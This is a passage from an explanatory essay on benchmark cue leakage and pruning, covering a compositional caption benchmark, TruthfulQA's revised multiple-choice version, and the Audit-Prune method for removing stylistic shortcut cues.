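*Where Does Composition Break?* (Gandhi, Olcay et al., 2026) applies SugarCrepe's approach on a larger scale. Its benchmark tests whether models that recognise objects, attributes and relations separately also recognise them within a longer caption. Each foil is an incorrect caption that changes one of these parts, for example by replacing "sofa" with "chair". Gandhi and colleagues had already discarded foils that language models rated as much more or much less likely than the correct caption, but text-only models could still distinguish many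 of the remaining foils from the correct captions.

The balancing procedure uses three text-only models: Vera, which rates plausibility; a grammar model; and GPT-2, which estimates how likely a sentence is. It calculates how often each model scores the correct caption higher, then removes the questions that push these rates furthest from chance, about 1% at a time. Before balancing, among captions that combine objects and relations, Vera scored the full correct caption above a foil with a different relation 66% of the time, and GPT-2 did so 75% of the time. After balancing, the rates for all three models were close to 50%.

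Filtering out items that a text-only classifier could predict removed nearly two thirds of the captions, reducing them from about 67,000 to 24,600. The loss was so large partly because each caption belonged to several comparisons, which had to be kept or removed together.

In a second test, a model chooses the correct caption from five, so chance is 20%. The table shows how often each text-only model did so before and after balancing, in per cent:

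| Parts in the caption | Part replaced | Share kept | Vera | Grammar model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, attributes | Object | 25 | 21 → 20 | 8 → 18 | 13 → 14 |
| Objects, relations | Relation | 55 | 36 → 20 | 17 → 20 | 28 → 20 |
| All three | Attribute | 60 | 23 → 20 | 17 → 19 | 25 → 19 |
| All three | Relation | 60 | 34 → 19 | 16 → 19 | 29 → 18 |

The first row shows a leak in the other direction, because the grammar model often scored the foils higher than the correct caption. With only two captions, a guesser could exploit this fully by choosing the lower-scoring one, but with five, ruling out the top-scoring caption and guessing among the other four would have scored only 23%. GPT-2's rate stayed at 14%, probably because Gandhi and colleagues had set a rule to keep at least a quarter of the questions at each caption length.

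SugarCrepe's grid is a stronger guarantee against text-only guessing than rates close to chance. Suppose GPT-2 strongly prefers one caption in half of the pairs and is always right about those, but slightly prefers one in the other half and is always wrong. Its rate is 50%, but a guesser that follows its strong preferences and reverses its weak ones scores 100%. The grid prevents this because it balances the size of the gaps between caption scores as well as their direction. In both benchmarks, the same text-only models were used for pruning and checking, so a new text-only model would be a better test of the remaining items.

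### TruthfulQA and its replacement

*TruthfulQA* still contained cues after one repair, which led to a second. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote its 817 questions, which span 38 categories and which some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. They intended models to write their own answers, but many evaluators used a multiple-choice version with one true answer and several false ones.

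In January 2025, TurnTrout showed that many answers in this version could be guessed even with the question hidden. Some false options were paraphrases of each other, and since only one option could be right, a guesser could rule out both. In other cases, the true answer was the odd one out, such as "nothing happens" among several kinds of accident. A guesser who applied these two tricks perfectly would score 79.6%, the figure mentioned earlier. The language model Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 66.6% when it applied them, compared with 22.4% for random guessing.

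Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, responded with a version that pairs each true answer with one false answer, so a model can't find the true one by eliminating paraphrases or picking the odd one out. They hand-picked false answers that express the misconception and, where possible, resemble the true answer in format and length. They dropped 27 questions that had no suitable false answer, leaving 790 pairs.

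Evans and colleagues doubt that models exploited the old flaw much, because nearly all models scored higher on the new version. If the extra options had helped models, the old version should have been easier. This is weak evidence because a model that doesn't know the answer is right half the time with two options but only about a fifth of the time with five or six, so it would score higher on the new version even if it had exploited the flaw in the old one.

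### Six features of style

The new version still leaked. Namjoo and colleagues showed this with six style features: whether an answer opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges with words such as "probably", its number of words, their average length, and how varied they are. With these features, the classifier reached 68.9% accuracy and an AUC of 0.715. The word "no" appears in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, and "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones.

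AUC is another name for AUROC, the measure from the first section. Here it is on a scale from 0 to 1, and guessing gives 0.5. If two true answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the true answer has the higher score in three of the four true-false pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

Always predicting the more common label can raise a classifier's accuracy but not its AUC. On OpenBookQA, where three quarters of the answers are false, a classifier using the six features reached 75.0% accuracy but an AUC of only 0.542.

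The worst of the 14 benchmarks that Namjoo and colleagues audited was the question-answering part of HaluEval, which tests whether models can recognise made-up answers. The classifier's AUC was 0.973. The made-up answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3. Without the length features, the AUC fell to 0.544. Another benchmark, HaluBench, copied 10,000 of its 14,900 items from HaluEval, so it has the same cue.

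Pruning works poorly when a cue is this strong. A classifier using the six features labels 94.4% of HaluEval's answers correctly, and by the formula for exact matching, pruning would leave an estimated 11% of the items. Rewriting the answers to similar lengths would preserve far more of the benchmark, but someone would then have to check them again.

### How Audit-Prune chooses pairs

For TruthfulQA, where the cues are weaker, Namjoo and colleagues developed a pruning method called Audit-Prune. It removes whole pairs, so the numbers of true and false answers stay equal:

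1. Train the six-feature classifier and calculate its AUC, keeping both answers of a pair in the same fold.
2. Score each pair by how strongly it supports the cues that the classifier uses.
3. Remove the pair with the highest score and return to step 1, until the AUC is at or below a chosen threshold.
4. Go through the removed pairs again and put back each one whose return keeps the AUC at or below the threshold. Repeat until no more can return.

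The score of pair i is

bᵢ = Σ_f |β_f| × |Δᵢ_f| × mᵢ_f

Here Δᵢ_f is the true answer's value for feature f minus the false answer's, divided by the feature's standard deviation. β_f is the classifier's weight for feature f. mᵢ_f is 1 if Δᵢ_f has the same sign as its average over all pairs, and 0 otherwise.

In an invented example with two features, true answers have more negations and more words on average. The number of negations has a standard deviation of 0.5 and a weight of 0.8, and the number of words has a standard deviation of 4 and a weight of 0.2.

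| Question | True answer | False answer | Gap in negations | Gap in words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Does sugar make children hyperactive?" | "No, research has found no such effect" | "Yes, it does" | +2 | +4 | 3.4 |
| "What is the capital of Australia?" | "Canberra, in the country's south-east" | "Sydney" | 0 | +4 | 0.2 |
| "How long can a goldfish remember things?" | "For several months" | "Not longer than a few seconds" | −1 | −3 | 0 |

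The first pair scores 0.8 × (2 / 0.5) + 0.2 × (4 / 4) = 3.4, so Audit-Prune removes it first. The goldfish pair scores zero because both of its gaps are opposite to the general pattern, and keeping it helps balance the others.

Namjoo and colleagues also tried scoring the pairs only once and removing them in that fixed order. However many pairs they removed, the AUC never fell below 0.583. When they retrained the classifier after every removal, the AUC fell to 0.509 with 401 pairs left. Like the single large removal of statements with "not", the fixed order probably fails because it keeps removing one kind of pair after the cue has begun to reverse.

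### What pruning did to TruthfulQA

With a threshold of 0.53, Audit-Prune kept 476 of the 790 pairs (60.3%), including 89 that it had removed and put back. This is close to the 62% that the formula for exact matching gives for an accuracy of 68.9%. The table compares this selection with two other ways of choosing 476 pairs. The last column shows how closely the ranking of 14 language models on the chosen pairs matches their ranking on all 790, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

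| Pairs | Accuracy of the six features | AUC | Agreement of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 790 | 68.9% | 0.715 | 1 |
| 476 at random | 69.2% | 0.715 | 0.945 |
| 476 chosen by AFLite | 58.1% | 0.603 | 0.951 |
| 476 chosen by Audit-Prune | 52.2% | 0.528 | 0.915 |

Random removal left the leak unchanged, so the improvement comes from the choice of pairs to remove. The comparison with AFLite is less informative because the test uses the same six features that Audit-Prune tries to balance. AFLite removed items that were predictable from a language model's representation of the answers, and it might well do better than Audit-Prune if the test used a classifier based on such representations.

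The ranking of models changed slightly more than with most random subsets. In a separate set of 50 random draws, only 8% agreed less well with the full ranking than the pruned set did. Namjoo and colleagues treat high agreement as evidence that the pruned set still measures the same thing. But the models range from the tiny DistilGPT-2 to a version of Qwen with 14 billion parameters, and almost any reasonable test would rank such different models similarly. If some of them had relied heavily on the cues, removing the cues should have changed the ranking. High agreement therefore suggests that pruning did little harm, but it is weaker evidence of how much pruning improved the benchmark.

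### A test with the cues reversed

To see whether the cues matter in training, Namjoo and colleagues had a language model write 131 pairs about other misconceptions with the style reversed. The false answers are longer and contain negations and hedges, while the true ones are short, plain assertions. For example, the false answer about whether juice cleanses remove toxins begins "Nothing cleanses accumulated toxins like fresh juice". Another 131 pairs on neutral subjects have no prescribed style. A second language model and the researchers checked the answers in both sets.

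They then trained classifiers on top of nine existing language models, using all of TruthfulQA, random sets of 476 pairs or the pruned set. The average accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Trained on | Reversed style | Natural style |
|---|---|---|
| All 790 pairs | 48.6 | 62.9 |
| 476 random pairs | 42.9 | 61.4 |
| 476 pruned pairs | 58.5 | 60.6 |

Training on the pruned pairs clearly helped five of the nine classifiers on pairs with the reversed style. None of the nine changed by more than chance on the natural pairs, so the gain came with little or no loss there. This is good evidence that classifiers trained on the full set learn to rely on style. The evidence comes from models trained on TruthfulQA, so it doesn't show that models only tested on it use the same cues.

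Some of the reversed answers are also awkwardly worded, because each false one had to assert a myth while containing two or three negations. An automatic check flagged 40 of 111 pairs because the rewritten false answer no longer made quite the same claim. Namjoo and colleagues checked those pairs against sources and kept them. Some errors on this set may still come from confusing sentences.

A classifier that used only the six features got every reversed pair wrong, even after training on the pruned set. The cue left in the pruned set is weak, but it must still point in the original direction, which is enough for a classifier to choose between two answers that differ greatly in style.

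### When "no" is the right answer

Since TruthfulQA asks about misconceptions, one can object that negation isn't an accident of style here, and that pruning removes good questions. Namjoo and colleagues accept that a denial is often appropriate, but argue that a general test of truthfulness shouldn't reveal so much through it. I think they are right about the leak, since a model that denied everything would look truthful. The objection has more force against the repair, as the share of pairs that survived in each category shows:

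| Category | Pairs before | Pairs after |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 10 | 1 |
| Nutrition | 16 | 3 |
| Superstitions | 22 | 6 |
| Myths and fairytales | 21 | 6 |
| Paranormal | 26 | 10 |
| Misconceptions (general) | 100 | 78 |
| Confusion between people | 23 | 19 |
| Subjective | 9 | 9 |

Superstitions, myths and the paranormal made up 8.7% of the original pairs but only 4.6% of those left after pruning. All 37 categories still have at least one pair, but politics has only one, which is too few to support any conclusion about that subject. A builder who wants to keep these subjects could add questions where the surprising answer is "yes", or where the misconception is a denial, as in the goldfish example. That takes more work than pruning, but "no" would then be wrong often enough to stop being a cue to the true answer.

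### A low score covers only the features tested

An AUC of 0.528 means that the six features reveal little about which answers in the pruned set are true, but other features may reveal more. Namjoo and colleagues cite a finding that a small language model reached 83% on the two-answer version of TruthfulQA after training on the answers alone, 14 points higher than a classifier using their six features. Some of that gap must come from knowledge, but the rest could come from cues in word choice or sentence structure that Audit-Prune doesn't measure.

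The AUC of 0.528 is probably also a little too low. Audit-Prune tried many combinations of pairs and accepted those that brought this particular AUC within the threshold, so it will have kept some that met it by luck. Recomputing the AUC on new folds would show part of this effect, and using a classifier with different features would be a stricter check.

Each feature added to the pruning itself is another basis for removing pairs. With several hundred pairs and many features, the loop would begin to fit chance patterns in the data.

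### The choice of classifier decides what goes

Two good classifiers can disagree about which items to remove. On VSI-Bench, Brown and colleagues compared the 200 questions that their language model would remove first with the 1,000 that the feature-based classifier would remove. Only 68 questions were in both groups, compared with about 39 expected by chance. The language model removed 0.4% of the questions about object size, while the feature-based classifier removed 31.2%. Replacing one language model with another of similar size also changed about 40% of the 1,000 questions ranked first for removal. Brown and colleagues conclude that there is no single correct pruned set.

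Pruning can also disadvantage the model that the builder uses as the filter. Suppose that model guesses the answers to 1,000 true-or-false items without seeing the context and gets 500 right. The builder removes those 500. If the model gives the same answers again without the context, it scores 0% on the remaining items, while other models still score about 50%. Even with the context, it gets an item wrong whenever it can't work out the answer and repeats its earlier guess. It will therefore rank below an equally able model that wasn't used as the filter.

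Builders of several recent benchmarks have similarly used existing language models to filter questions, for example by removing those the models could answer without the image. Namjoo and colleagues warn that such filtering may not work against stronger models, which can answer more of the remaining questions from memory. A builder can limit both problems by pruning with a classifier that won't be evaluated on the benchmark, averaging its predictions over many training runs, and measuring the remaining leak with a different kind of model.
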